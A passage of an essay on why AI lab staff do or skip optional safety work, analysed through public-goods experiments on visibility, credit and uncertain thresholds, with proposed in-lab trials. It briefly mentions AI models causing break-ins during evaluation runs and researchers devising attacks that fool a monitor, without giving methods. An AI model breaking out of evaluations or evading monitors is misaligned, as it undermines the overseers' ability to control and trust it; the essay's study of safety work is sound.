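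Reputation can discourage safety work as well as reward it. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading labs, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become a low-status label in Silicon Valley. She thought this kept impressionable young people out of safety careers. Technical safety research seemed less affected by the stigma, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had raised the alarm. If she is right, researchers can lose standing by arguing that their company should slow down, even though technical work such as finding a clever way to detect sabotage can improve it.

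This evidence has limits. Carlini and Carlsmith are prominent people explaining a job change in public, where citing impact sounds better than citing prestige. Carlini admits that he received special treatment. Sun's account is a journalist's impression rather than a sample, and she was mostly asking why people build AI, not why they make it safer. None of the three discusses why someone would spend an afternoon checking a test environment without being assigned to do it.

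In the wider workforce, at least, many people value their work for more than money. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, in which a third of those with jobs valued their role for its own sake. Groups attached to their jobs for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer, or do something like work, if they lost the job but kept a guaranteed income. These motives were about as common among high earners as among low earners, so there's no reason to assume that well-paid engineers lack them. But people's answers about a hypothetical future may not predict what they would do.

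### Interesting research and dull checks

If private rewards drive voluntary work, people will choose tasks for the reward rather than for how much good the work does. Suppose our engineer has a free day. She could invent a new attack on a monitor, which would be worth 5 units in total to the lab's 50 staff, and the chance of a paper from it is worth 2 units to her. Or she could retest a repaired environment, which would be worth 20 units to the staff but earn her no credit. Either task takes a day of her time, which she values at 1 unit. Counting her own fiftieth of the benefit, she gains 1.1 units from the attack and loses 0.6 from the retest. She therefore works on the attack, although the retest would have been worth four times as much to the group.

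A researcher gets credit for a discovery only if she makes it first, so she has a reason not to wait for a colleague to run the experiment. A lab that depends on volunteers should therefore get plenty of novel, publishable research and too little maintenance, documentation and checking. Several people may even race for the same result while nobody updates the documentation. Hirshleifer's theory implies nearly the opposite, that best-shot research is under-supplied more than weakest-link checks. But his theory leaves out credit, so the person who makes a discovery gets no more from it than anyone else.

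Anthropic's record partly fits this prediction. The open internet connection behind the July 2026 incidents and the faulty training environments of that spring were both lapses in dull checking. Carlini mentions that Anthropic publishes its safety research, while other people have the job of applying known good practice to the product. A lab might have to assign that work because few people would volunteer for it.

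These cases are only suggestive. Overwork could explain the faulty environments, and a misunderstanding between two firms left the connection open. Assigning people to apply known methods may be a sensible division of labour. We also don't know how much useful research went undone in the same months, because undone research causes no incidents that outsiders could count. A better test would be to ask staff which unassigned safety tasks they think are most useful, then compare their answers with how they spend their optional hours.

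The prediction also depends on which reward people want. Papers and promotions tend to come from work that others can see and admire, but a dull check could give someone just as clear a conscience, and someone who thinks of herself as a careful engineer might find the dull check more rewarding.

### How to tell a reward from a belief in one's own effect

The obvious objection to the reward theory is that nobody can tell people's motives from their actions. An engineer who spends a weekend finding a flaw might want the credit, or might believe that nobody else would find it. Worse, a defender of the theory could attribute any good deed to the warm glow of doing good, which would make the theory impossible to disprove.

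But the theory does make testable predictions about how people respond when circumstances change. The table compares someone who volunteers only because her contribution may decide the outcome with people who volunteer for a clear conscience or for reputation.

| What changes | She thinks she may be pivotal | She wants a clear conscience | She wants a reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague will certainly do the same work | Stops | May carry on | Carries on only if there is credit left |
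| Nobody will learn who did the work | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |
| The result becomes ten times as valuable, but earns no more credit | More willing | May not change | Does not change |
| A better-qualified colleague offers to swap tasks | Accepts | May prefer to do it herself | Keeps the task that earns more credit |

The swap is the easiest of these to try in a lab. Suppose a worried researcher is about to spend a week checking network logs, and an infrastructure engineer offers to do it in a day if she reviews some of his code in return. If she wants the logs checked, she should gladly accept. If she refuses, she probably wants something from doing the work herself, such as credit, practice or the feeling of having helped.

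Many people have several motives at once, and sometimes these lead to the same action. Carlini thinks security research should be public because everyone needs to learn from it quickly. He expects to have an effect by publishing, but publishing also earns a researcher a reputation, so we can't tell from his insistence on it which matters more to him. We would learn more from knowing what he would do with a discovery that one lab could use immediately but nobody could ever publish.

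## Do people contribute less when no one can see it?

A safety discovery that nobody could publish would do little for its finder's reputation. If people do safety work for credit, they should do less of it where colleagues and managers can't tell who did what. Those who expect free-riding by default predict the same, since nobody can reward or punish work they can't see. But people who act from conscience, or who think their contribution may be pivotal, should keep contributing. Conditional cooperators don't need to be seen either, but they need some idea of what other people are contributing.

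### What an audience adds

Psychologists call the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone "social loafing". *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 studies and found an average difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, which means the average person working alone tried harder than about two-thirds of those working in a group. People loafed much less when someone could evaluate their individual part. They also loafed less when the task meant something to them and when they expected their co-workers to do badly. That last result fits people who consider whether the group needs them. Conditional cooperators would instead do less if they expected little of their colleagues.

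In most workplaces, people who know how much each colleague did also know who did it. *Public goods experiments without confidentiality* (Andreoni and Petrie, 2004) tested the effects of these two kinds of information separately. Students in Wisconsin played a linear public-goods game in groups of five, with 20 tokens each per round. A student earned 2 cents for each token she kept, while each token she contributed paid 1 cent to every member of the group, including her. Everyone learned the group's total contribution after each round. Some groups also saw each member's contribution, some saw photographs of the members, and some saw both together.

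| What members saw besides the total | Average share of tokens given | How often a student gave nothing | How often a student gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Amounts | 27% | 46% | 10% |
| Photographs | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Amounts next to photographs | 48% | 22% | 20% |

Showing students only the amounts given or only photographs made no statistically significant difference to average giving, but showing both raised it by 59 per cent. Students whom nobody could identify still gave nearly two-thirds as much as those whom everybody could, far more than a theory based only on reputation would predict. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because only one session of 20 students saw neither amounts nor photographs, and the statistical tests treated students who had played together as independent.

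Showing group members how much others gave, but not who gave it, can also reduce contributions. When members saw only the amounts, students who regularly opened with small contributions outnumbered the generous openers in 80 per cent of groups, and the other students in those groups gave 27 per cent of their tokens. In the few groups where generous openers were in the majority, the other students gave 84 per cent.

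Evidence from real workplaces also suggests that people work harder when fast colleagues can see them. *Peers at Work* (Mas and Moretti, 2009) studied supermarket cashiers, whose pay depended little on their speed. Customers join the shortest queue, so a slow cashier makes more work for the others. A cashier sped up when a fast colleague started work behind her and could watch her, but not when the colleague started in front of her, where she could watch the colleague.

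In the working-paper version of their study, Mas and Moretti (2006) estimated that cashiers worked 1.7 per cent harder when their co-workers were 10 per cent more productive. Almost all of the increase came from the slower cashiers. When a new colleague arrived, whether fast or slow, the cashiers she could see sped up and those she couldn't see slowed down. This looks very much like free-riding by people who thought nobody would notice, and it is hard to explain by conscience or infectious enthusiasm.

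Police staff in Manchester behaved similarly. *Peer Pressure and Manager Pressure in Organisations* (Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, 2025) studied about 300 people who answered emergency calls from a shared queue. Their shifts started and ended at different times, so the people sitting next to them changed as they worked. When colleagues filled both adjacent desks, a worker took 7 per cent more calls, with no sign of worse work. The change was immediate and lasted until the neighbours left. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Herbst and Mas (2015), which found that workers typically become 1 per cent more productive when their co-workers are 10 per cent more productive. This is somewhat below the supermarket estimate.

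These effects are much smaller than the difference in Wisconsin, probably because answering calls and scanning groceries are compulsory. A cashier who slacks still has to serve the customer in front of her, but an engineer can skip an optional check. The cashiers' free-riding is therefore a reason to worry about free-riding in hidden safety work, but we can't use it to estimate how much occurs.

### When the record is wrong

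Colleagues often have some idea of who contributes, but get it wrong. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) tested how such mistakes affect groups whose members can punish one another. In the experiment, 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round a student either kept 20 points or contributed them, which gave 10 points to every member. Each student would earn 30 points a round if all contributed and 20 if none did. In half of the groups, students knew that each contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing to the others as no contribution.

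In some groups, members could not punish each other. In others, a student could give up 1 point to take 3 from another member, or 6 in the groups with severe punishment.

| | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, faulty records | Earnings, faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary punishment | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
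| Severe punishment | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With faulty records, ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions but left students with less than they would have had by contributing nothing at all. They kept punishing one another throughout the 50 rounds. Those who had contributed and received punishment anyway were less likely to contribute in the next round. (A simple comparison of group averages could not rule out chance as the reason why earnings were lower than without punishment. The evidence that faulty records lowered earnings where ordinary punishment was available is stronger.)

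A small error rate does so much damage because people who did the work soon make up a large share of those recorded as idle. Suppose 90 of 100 engineers do their optional checks and the record misses one check in ten. It will then show 19 people as having done nothing, nine of whom did the work. If the record misses half of all checks, which seems plausible for work such as reading transcripts, it will show 55 people as idle, and a manager who scolded all of them would be wrong about 45.

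Moving the power to punish from individual members to a single authority or a majority vote may help. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer, 2016) found that a single authority ended the punishment of cooperative members but did not increase cooperation. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) found that groups that decided punishments by majority vote cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished each other individually, whether the records were accurate or faulty. One person's mistake or grudge isn't enough to win a vote, but a vote can't correct an error in a record that everyone relies on.

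### Effort, output and effect on risk

Visible safety work can mean visible effort, visible output or a visible effect on risk. If an engineer spends two days testing an environment and reports four faults, the two days are her effort and the four faults are her output. The effect is the harm that would have followed if she had stayed at her usual work, which nobody can observe directly.

Supermarket scanners and the police phone system already recorded output, yet people worked harder when a colleague could also see their effort. A lab could record both output and effort for much of its safety work through time sheets, test logs and bug reports, but it would still know little about the work's effect.

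Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 evaluation runs. Suppose an engineer thinks she has found a way to halve that rate, and her team then completes 10,000 runs. The team has a 65 per cent chance of seeing no break-ins if her precaution does nothing, and an 81 per cent chance if it works. A manager who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should be only about 55 per cent confident that the precaution works after 10,000 runs with no break-ins. Waiting for the result is therefore a poor way to decide who deserves credit.

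Some safety work has a visible effect. A researcher can show her colleagues an attack that fools a monitor, then show the same attack failing after she fixes the weakness. An engineer who repairs a system after an accident gets more obvious credit than one who prevents an accident. If people work for credit, they will prefer demonstrations and repairs after accidents to preventive work that no one notices, even in a lab that records everyone's hours.

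### Colleagues and managers

Colleagues and managers may want different things from the same person. In Manchester, the effect of a neighbour was stronger at desks further from a supervisor, so colleagues partly replaced the supervisor's monitoring. The effect was also 60 per cent larger when the same manager evaluated both neighbours. Even the same two people affected each other more during periods when they shared an evaluator.

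Battiston and colleagues think this happens because people's impressions of their neighbours eventually reach the manager. They can't rule out that managers informally compared the people they evaluated, which would make neighbours rivals. On either explanation, the neighbours seem to have mattered partly because of what the manager might think.

Making work visible helps when the manager wants it done. But a manager may dislike a report that delays a launch or a letter that criticises the company. Suppose raising a concern takes 1 unit of an engineer's effort, and her colleagues' respect is worth 1.5 units to her if they know about it. If only they find out, she gains 0.5. If her manager also finds out and his annoyance does her 2 units of harm, she loses 1.5. She is better off keeping quiet if she thinks the chance of him finding out is more than one in four. In an open-plan office it could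 easily be higher than that, so making her concern more visible could silence her.

Anonymous signatures, which "We Will Not Be Divided" allowed, avoid this problem. If the organisers have verified it, each anonymous signature also gives conditional cooperators better evidence of a sincere colleague than a public one does, because nobody can win approval by signing anonymously.

People mostly want their names known when they have no boss to fear. Andreoni and Petrie let some groups choose between a public account and an anonymous one that paid the same. Students put 53 per cent of their tokens in the public account and 3 per cent in the anonymous one. That total of 56 per cent was higher than the 48 per cent students gave when the experimenters published every contribution, though the difference could have been due to chance. A typical comment was that nobody should use the anonymous account,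 because the others would assume you had kept the money.

A lab that lets people choose whether to sign their safety work would therefore probably lose few of the contributions that managers welcome. When managers dislike the work, people are not entirely free to leave their names off, because colleagues may notice whose name is missing.

### People do what others can count

Making work visible usually means choosing what to display, and people adjust to that choice. In another of Andreoni and Petrie's sessions, the screen showed only whether each student had given 0–14 tokens or 15–20. The share of contributions at exactly 15 tokens rose from 12 to 32 per cent, but average giving hardly changed. About a fifth of contributions were still the full 20 tokens, although 15 would have put the student in the same category, so some students evidently cared about more than how others saw them.

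Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift when an employer pays for measurable tasks, and recognition can have the same effect. Suppose an engineer has 12 hours a month for safety work. She can find and report any fault in an hour. Fixing a minor fault takes another hour and removes 1 unit of risk. Fixing a serious one takes another five hours and removes 10 units. Nobody else has time to fix what she reports. The table shows what she would do if she cared only about reducing risk, or only about a published count.

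| What she tries to maximise | Faults reported | Faults fixed | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Count of reports filed | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Count of problems fixed | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Counting an engineer's reports encourages her to look busy without making anything safer. Counting fixes is better, but it steers her towards minor faults. The lab could give more credit for fixing serious faults, but someone would then have to judge how serious each one was, and the engineer would have a reason to exaggerate.

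Publishing a count of fixes can still be worthwhile. An engineer who wants only recognition would do nothing without the count, but would remove 6 units of risk with it. However, the count could also draw an engineer who was already removing 20 units away from that more useful work. If every engineer followed the count, publishing it would help only if fewer than 30 per cent of them would otherwise do the more useful work. If conscientious engineers ignored it, like the students who kept giving all 20 tokens, publishing it would do no harm.

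### A trial inside a lab

None of these experiments involved optional safety work, but a lab could run one that did. Suppose 40 teams own training environments. The lab could send everyone in a team a monthly note naming the members who retested a repaired environment. The notes would start in January for 20 randomly chosen teams and in July for the rest. The lab should assign whole teams, not individuals, because teammates would notice who was getting credit.

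Counting retests alone would not be enough, since people might do more of them by neglecting other work. An auditor could also plant harmless faults in places the note does not cover, such as copies of network logs, and count how many each team reports. With ten faults per team, each half of the lab would have 200. If the waiting teams reported 30 per cent and the others 45 per cent, the difference would probably not be luck. A difference between 30 and 35 per cent easily could be. Because some teams are more careful than others, even the larger difference would be less certain than it looks.

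If people do safety work mainly for credit, the note naming members who ran a retest should increase retests and perhaps reduce the number of planted faults they find. Neither number should change much if people do the work from conscience or because they think their own effort may decide the outcome. Some teams could instead be told only how many members ran a retest. If that increased retests as much as naming them did, people probably wanted to know what their colleagues were doing more than they wanted credit. Forty teams may be too few to test both kinds of note at once.

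The trial should also compare sending notes only to the team with sending them to its manager as well. Including the manager might work better for retests, which managers presumably want. Someone outside the company should keep a separate count of concerns that could delay a launch. At Anthropic, the METR researchers with employee-level access could record how many concerns staff brought them from each group of teams, without telling managers who had raised them.

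## Does not knowing how much is enough raise or lower effort?

A lab could know who had retested which environment and still not know how many retests it needed. In the earlier example of a joint letter, everyone knew the provision threshold was 40 signatures. In practice, an employee has to guess both how much her colleagues will do and how much work is needed.

### How uncertainty changes the chance of being pivotal

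Suppose again that 200 employees are considering a letter, but the threshold at which management responds is equally likely to be any number of signatures from 30 to 50. An employee is pivotal if the threshold is exactly one more than the number of colleagues who sign. The table compares her chance of being pivotal in this case with her chance when the threshold is certainly 40, and when it could be any number from 1 to 200.

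| Probability that each colleague signs | Threshold is 40 | Threshold is 30 to 50 | Threshold is 1 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Signing is still worthwhile when her chance of being pivotal is at least c/v. If she expects about 40 colleagues to sign, replacing a known threshold with a range of 30 to 50 makes her less willing, because success must be worth about 22c to her instead of 14c. If she expects only about 20, the same change makes her more willing, because success must be worth about 800c instead of 50,000c. Some vagueness about the threshold therefore helps a letter that seems to be failing and hurts one that is close to its target.

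### When more uncertainty brings more contributors

McBride proved that the overall effect depends on how valuable the good is relative to what each contributor gives up. In a large class of cases, spreading the possible thresholds more widely around the same average raises the number of contributors in equilibrium if that relative value is high enough, and lowers it otherwise.

He illustrates this with a group of five people, each of whom either contributes or does not. The table shows how many contribute in the best equilibrium as the threshold becomes less certain.

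| c/v | Threshold is 3 | Threshold is 2, 3 or 4 | Threshold is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When the threshold is known to be 3, each of three contributors is sure to be pivotal. When it is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, each of four contributors is pivotal only if it is 4, a one-in-three chance. At that chance, people whose c/v is 0.3 still contribute, but people whose c/v is 0.45 do not. With five equally likely thresholds, the chance drops to one in five, and only people whose c/v is 0.15 still contribute.

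In the bottom row the group always succeeds, whatever the range, and the fourth and fifth people contribute only because the group doesn't know that three would be enough. But uncertainty also helps there. When the threshold is certain to be 3, nobody contributing is also an equilibrium. When it might be 1, a lone contributor has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, which makes contributing worthwhile at a c/v of 0.15, so nobody contributing is no longer an equilibrium.

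In earlier models, people could give any amount. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, found that with enough uncertainty a group provides too little in every equilibrium, and that in some cases a tiny amount of uncertainty is enough. This is compatible with McBride's result, since contributions can rise and still fall short of what would be best for the group. Suleiman (1997), in *Provision of step-level public goods under uncertainty*, compared three ways a person might decide what to give when the threshold is random: by their own expected return, cooperatively, or strategically. According to McBride, both studies found that uncertainty does not always reduce contributions.

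### When any total could be enough

The last column of the letter table, where the chance never changes, is a special case. Suppose a group has 200 people, the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 200, and C of an employee's colleagues contribute. Her contribution raises the chance of success from C/200 to (C + 1)/200, an increase of 1/200 whether C is 0, 40 or 199.

Her contribution is therefore worth v/200 to each person in the group, whatever the others do, which makes this the linear game. If v is less than 200c, an employee who counts only her own benefit never contributes, even though the group gains from every contribution as long as v is more than c. With a known threshold of 40, the same 200 people could name 40 contributors, and each would have good reason to do her part. Complete ignorance about the threshold brings back the free-riding that a known threshold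 can prevent.

Refunds do not rescue the effort. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, analyzed a game in which people get their contributions back if the total falls short, and in which the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. In the only equilibrium, each person gives

½ × (v − K),

where K is the total she expects from everyone else, or nothing if K is more than v. Suppose 200 engineers each value a safer test system at 10 days of work, and the system might need anything from 0 to 2,000 days. By this formula each of them offers about 24 minutes. Together they offer just under 10 days, and have about a 1-in-200 chance of success. They would do best to offer five days each, which would give them an even chance.

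### Small groups and a reward

*Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) tested the five-person example on students in Los Angeles. In each round the computer formed new groups of five and gave everyone one token to keep or spend. If enough members spent theirs, everyone in the group received a reward. The reward was 3 tokens in one session and 6 in the other thirteen. The table shows the averages from the eighth round onwards.

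| Reward | Number who had to spend | Predicted number who spend | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 3 tokens | 1 to 5 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 6 tokens | 3 | 3 | 3.43 |
| 6 tokens | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3.45 |
| 6 tokens | 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.56 |

Uncertainty lowered contributions when the reward was small and raised them when it was large, as the theory predicts, but the changes were slight. The range of possible thresholds changed halfway through seven sessions, and contributions moved in the predicted direction in only four of them. Over all rounds, half of the students spent their token when the reward was 3 and the threshold was anywhere from 1 to 5. That case is a linear game, and people usually give about half when they first play one.

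McBride also paid students to predict what the others would do. Students were less discouraged from contributing when they expected the group to succeed without them than when they expected it to fail whatever they did. This suggests that an engineer at an AI lab would be more willing to join a safety effort that already looks well staffed than one that looks hopeless.

Other early experiments were less encouraging. Wit and Wilke (1998) and Au (2004) had people contribute one after another, and McBride reports that in both experiments people gave less when the threshold was more uncertain. In Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport's *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods with Uncertain Provision Threshold and Continuous Contribution*, the effect of uncertainty depended on the average threshold, but later papers contradict each other about how. McBride's working paper says that uncertainty could increase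 contributions when the average was low, while Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, say that it increased them when the average was high.

### Groups trying to avoid a catastrophe

Uncertainty harms cooperation far more in experiments designed to resemble climate negotiations. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, every member lost €15.

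When students knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, no group avoided it, and nine of the ten contributed so little that they had no chance. The average group total fell from 151 chips to 77. Students also proposed higher targets when they didn't know the threshold, 166 chips on average instead of 152, but 82 per cent of them gave less than they had pledged.

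Uncertainty about the damage had no such effect. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but the threshold was fixed at 150, all ten groups avoided the loss. Barrett (2012) had derived the same contrast theoretically in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*. By analogy, a lab's staff could disagree about how bad an accident would be and still work together to prevent it, as long as they agreed on what preventing it would take.

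The students' incentives explain the collapse. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range 100 chips wide, each extra chip within that range cuts the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who contributes it. She also gets €0.05 for certain, so she gets back €0.20 for a €1 chip. The group as a whole gets back €2, so it would do best to contribute all 200 chips.

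Each chip reduces the expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range, so a chip matters more when the range is narrower. The sure €0.05 leaves €0.95 of the chip's price to recover, so a selfish player breaks even when the range is 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested both narrower and wider ranges than this, with ten groups for each.

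| Chips needed | Chance that one more chip decides the outcome | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Certain for the 150th chip | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 1 in 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 1 in 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, while no group in the third row had any chance. A small increase in uncertainty was enough to move groups from mostly keeping their promises to mostly failing.

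The same calculation accounts for much of the difference from McBride's experiment. With a reward of 6 tokens and the widest range, his students had a one-in-five chance of being pivotal, which was above the c/v of one-sixth, so contributing was still worthwhile. With a range of 100 chips, the chance was 1 in 100, well below the equivalent of c/v, which was about one-sixteenth. The result depends on how small one person's contribution is compared with the range of totals that might be enough. Members of a group of five that might need anywhere from one to five contributors have much more reason to contribute than members of a group that might need anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

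### Unknown odds and late warnings

People in those experiments knew the odds, but Dannenberg and colleagues also tested what happens when people don't. The researchers gave 300 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and saw what every other member had put in. If the fund fell short of the threshold after the last round, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left.

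All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. When it could be anything from €0 to €240 and the students knew the odds, groups gave about €100 on average, and four of 20 reached €120. For another 20 groups, the odds depended on other people's unseen choices. In one version, a student in another room had spread 50 balls over the possible thresholds however they liked. These 20 groups gave about €84 on average, and only one reached €120.

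Some of this decline was reasonable. When every possible threshold was equally likely, €100 was the best total for the group, because people who have already given away most of their money gain little by protecting the rest. When students didn't know the odds, totals fell further and varied widely, from €26 to €120, but direct comparisons between the groups couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the further drop.

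A group's outcome often depended on how it began. In one version with unknown odds, the group that finished lowest had put in €6 in the first round, and the group that finished highest had put in €14. By the end, the gap had grown from €8 to €92. When the threshold was known to be €120, groups that started slowly caught up. In a questionnaire, 31 per cent of all the students said they had given less than they planned because others gave little, while 6 per cent said they had given more because others gave a lot. This looks like conditional cooperation, and it suggests that people adjust to what others give most when they have no clear target.

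Better information can still help after a group has started. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran the same kind of game with 240 people in Western Australia. Some groups began with a range of $0 to $240 and unexpectedly received a narrower one halfway through.

| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
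|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

After receiving the most precise warning, groups gave clearly more in the second half than groups that received no warning. The number of groups reaching $120 rose from three to seven, but this could have been due to chance. Only two of the groups with that warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this required just $22 of each person's starting $40.

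### Which case is a lab?

An AI lab has the features that did the most harm in these experiments. One engineer's afternoon of work is tiny compared with the range of totals that might be enough, and nobody knows how likely each total is to be enough. She also gets less feedback than the students, who saw what everyone had given after each round. In a lab, an open internet connection can go unnoticed for months.

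The stakes are also far higher than €15, which could outweigh the other factors for people who count the benefit to others. Suppose a lab might need anything from 0 to 100,000 extra days of checking to get protection worth $8 billion to the world. If all totals are equally likely, each day has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making the difference, so its expected value is $80,000. An engineer who weighed strangers' losses at a hundredth of her own would value a day of checking at $800 and might well do it, while one who counted only her own $10,000 gain from the protection would value the day at 10 cents. The first engineer would also have no reason to stop if her colleagues did nothing, since the chance that her day makes the difference is the same whatever they do.

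So when it's very unclear how much work is enough, people who care about strangers may keep working while those who think mainly of the company or their own jobs stop. People who contribute only when they see others doing so could continue or stop, depending on what they see in the first few weeks. A lab that wanted to keep them contributing would make sure that some respected people started early and that others knew about it.

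Staff may also disagree about whether a threshold exists. Some might think that every check lowers the risk a little, so each is worth something whatever colleagues do, just as it is when the threshold is equally likely to be any total. Others might think that no amount of careful work by employees would make a powerful system safe. If our engineer gives that view a 50 per cent chance, her day is worth $400 instead of $800, which might still be enough to justify the work. If she is nearly sure of it, she will see the work as a lost cause, the thought that most discouraged McBride's students. Managers should still be wary of telling staff that there is no threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than none.

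### When a company says what is enough

A company can try to remove the uncertainty by stating what counts as enough. It can write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies this approach to training AI models. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing severe risks from its models, in February 2026. Labs also set narrower standards, such as the criteria that Anthropic's reassigned product engineers had to meet in the spring of 2026.

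A stated threshold could increase effort by showing people that their part matters. Suppose a company won't start a training run until it has a complete safety case, and the case rests on ten claims, each needing evidence from a different person. Each of the ten then knows the run depends on her. They are in the same position as the named contributors in van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes's experiment, whose groups always succeeded. A safety case that openly lists its weakest evidence would also show volunteers where to spend their spare time.

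People may stop at the line a company sets, even if safety requires more. Of the ten groups in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment that knew they needed €120, seven gave exactly that, and the most generous gave €126. Anything more would have been wasted in their case, but a company's line is only an estimate of what safety requires. If the true threshold had been equally likely to be anything from €0 to €240, a group that stopped at €120 would still have had almost an even chance of disaster.

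Whether a stated threshold does more good than harm also depends on how teams' contributions combine. Suppose half of a lab's teams would each do 20 retests a month if left alone, and the other half would each do four. If the company announces that ten is enough and every team then does ten, the average falls from 12 to ten. That is a loss if the benefit depends on the total. Under the weakest-link rule, where the benefit depends on the team that does the least, the lab is better off because the minimum rises from four to ten.

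A definition of "enough" can also be too narrow. Anthropic's spring effort missed third-party evaluations, so a team could have met all the criteria without looking at the open internet connection. However, there is no evidence that anyone stopped work because of the criteria.

Staff may also ignore a line that has no consequences. Students in the uncertain versions of Dannenberg and colleagues' game proposed targets of about €120, but only one of those 40 groups collected what its members had proposed. Barrett and Dannenberg point to a similar failure among governments. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, but the cuts that countries then pledged virtually guaranteed that they would miss it. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a threshold deters free-riding when nature sets it and everyone knows where it is, but that a target agreed by negotiators cannot do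 the same. A lab can do somewhat better, because it can refuse to train or release a model until staff have met its line, although meeting the line would not guarantee that the model is safe.

Managers might even prefer to keep the threshold vague. McBride points out that a group may not want to learn more about its threshold if doing so would reduce contributions, and that a leader who knows more than the others may choose what to reveal. In the five-person example, when c/v is 0.15, all five staff contribute if they are unsure of the threshold, but only three do if they know that three are enough. The extra two could matter a great deal if the leader is wrong about the threshold. But if c/v were 0.45, three would contribute if she told them the threshold and none would if she didn't, and she would have to know her staff well to tell which case applied.

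### Finding out whether people stop

A lab that has already announced how much work is enough could check its own records for the effect. If the target is ten retests a month and teams treat it as a stopping point, more teams should do exactly ten after the announcement, and fewer should do 15 or 20. If the less active teams catch up and the others carry on as before, the target has done no harm, at least to retests.

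To learn how uncertainty itself affects effort, the lab could describe the same estimate differently to different teams. It could tell a random third of the teams that its best guess is ten retests a month. It could tell another third that its best guess is ten but that the right number might be anything from five to 15, and give the rest no figure. Both statements would be honest. The lab should also do as McBride did and ask people beforehand how much they expect their colleagues to do and how likely they think their own work is to decide the outcome.

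If teams that heard the range did more than teams that heard only the best guess, uncertainty would be making people more careful, as it should when they value the result highly. If the teams that heard the range did less, the lab would have reason to give precise targets and set them well above its best guess. The comparison would be most useful for people who had said they cared a lot about the result, because McBride's theory and the Magdeburg groups' results suggest opposite effects for them.

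## How much difference can employees make, and do they judge it rightly?

How much voluntary work people do depends partly on how much difference they think it makes, a belief psychologists call perceived efficacy. An engineer may skip a check that would have prevented an accident because she underestimates her influence, or spend her evenings on work that changes nothing because she overestimates it.

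### Feeling dispensable

People try less hard when they think the group can manage without them, even if everyone can see what they do. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, had 189 undergraduates of high or low ability do tasks in groups of two, four or eight. The group's result depended on everyone's combined performance in some tasks, only on the best member's in others (the best-shot rule), and only on the worst member's in the rest (the weakest-link rule). As the researchers had predicted, ability had opposite effects under the best-shot and weakest-link rules. Weaker students had little reason to try when only the best performance counted, and stronger students had little reason to try when only the worst did.

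Kerr and Bruun found no effect of group size in that experiment, which they blamed on a fault in the procedure. They corrected the fault for a second experiment with 73 students, who tried less hard in larger groups under both rules. Each student's performance was identifiable in groups of every size, so anonymity does not explain the lower effort. In a third experiment, with 108 students, they examined how people learn from performance feedback that they are dispensable, and the results were broadly similar.

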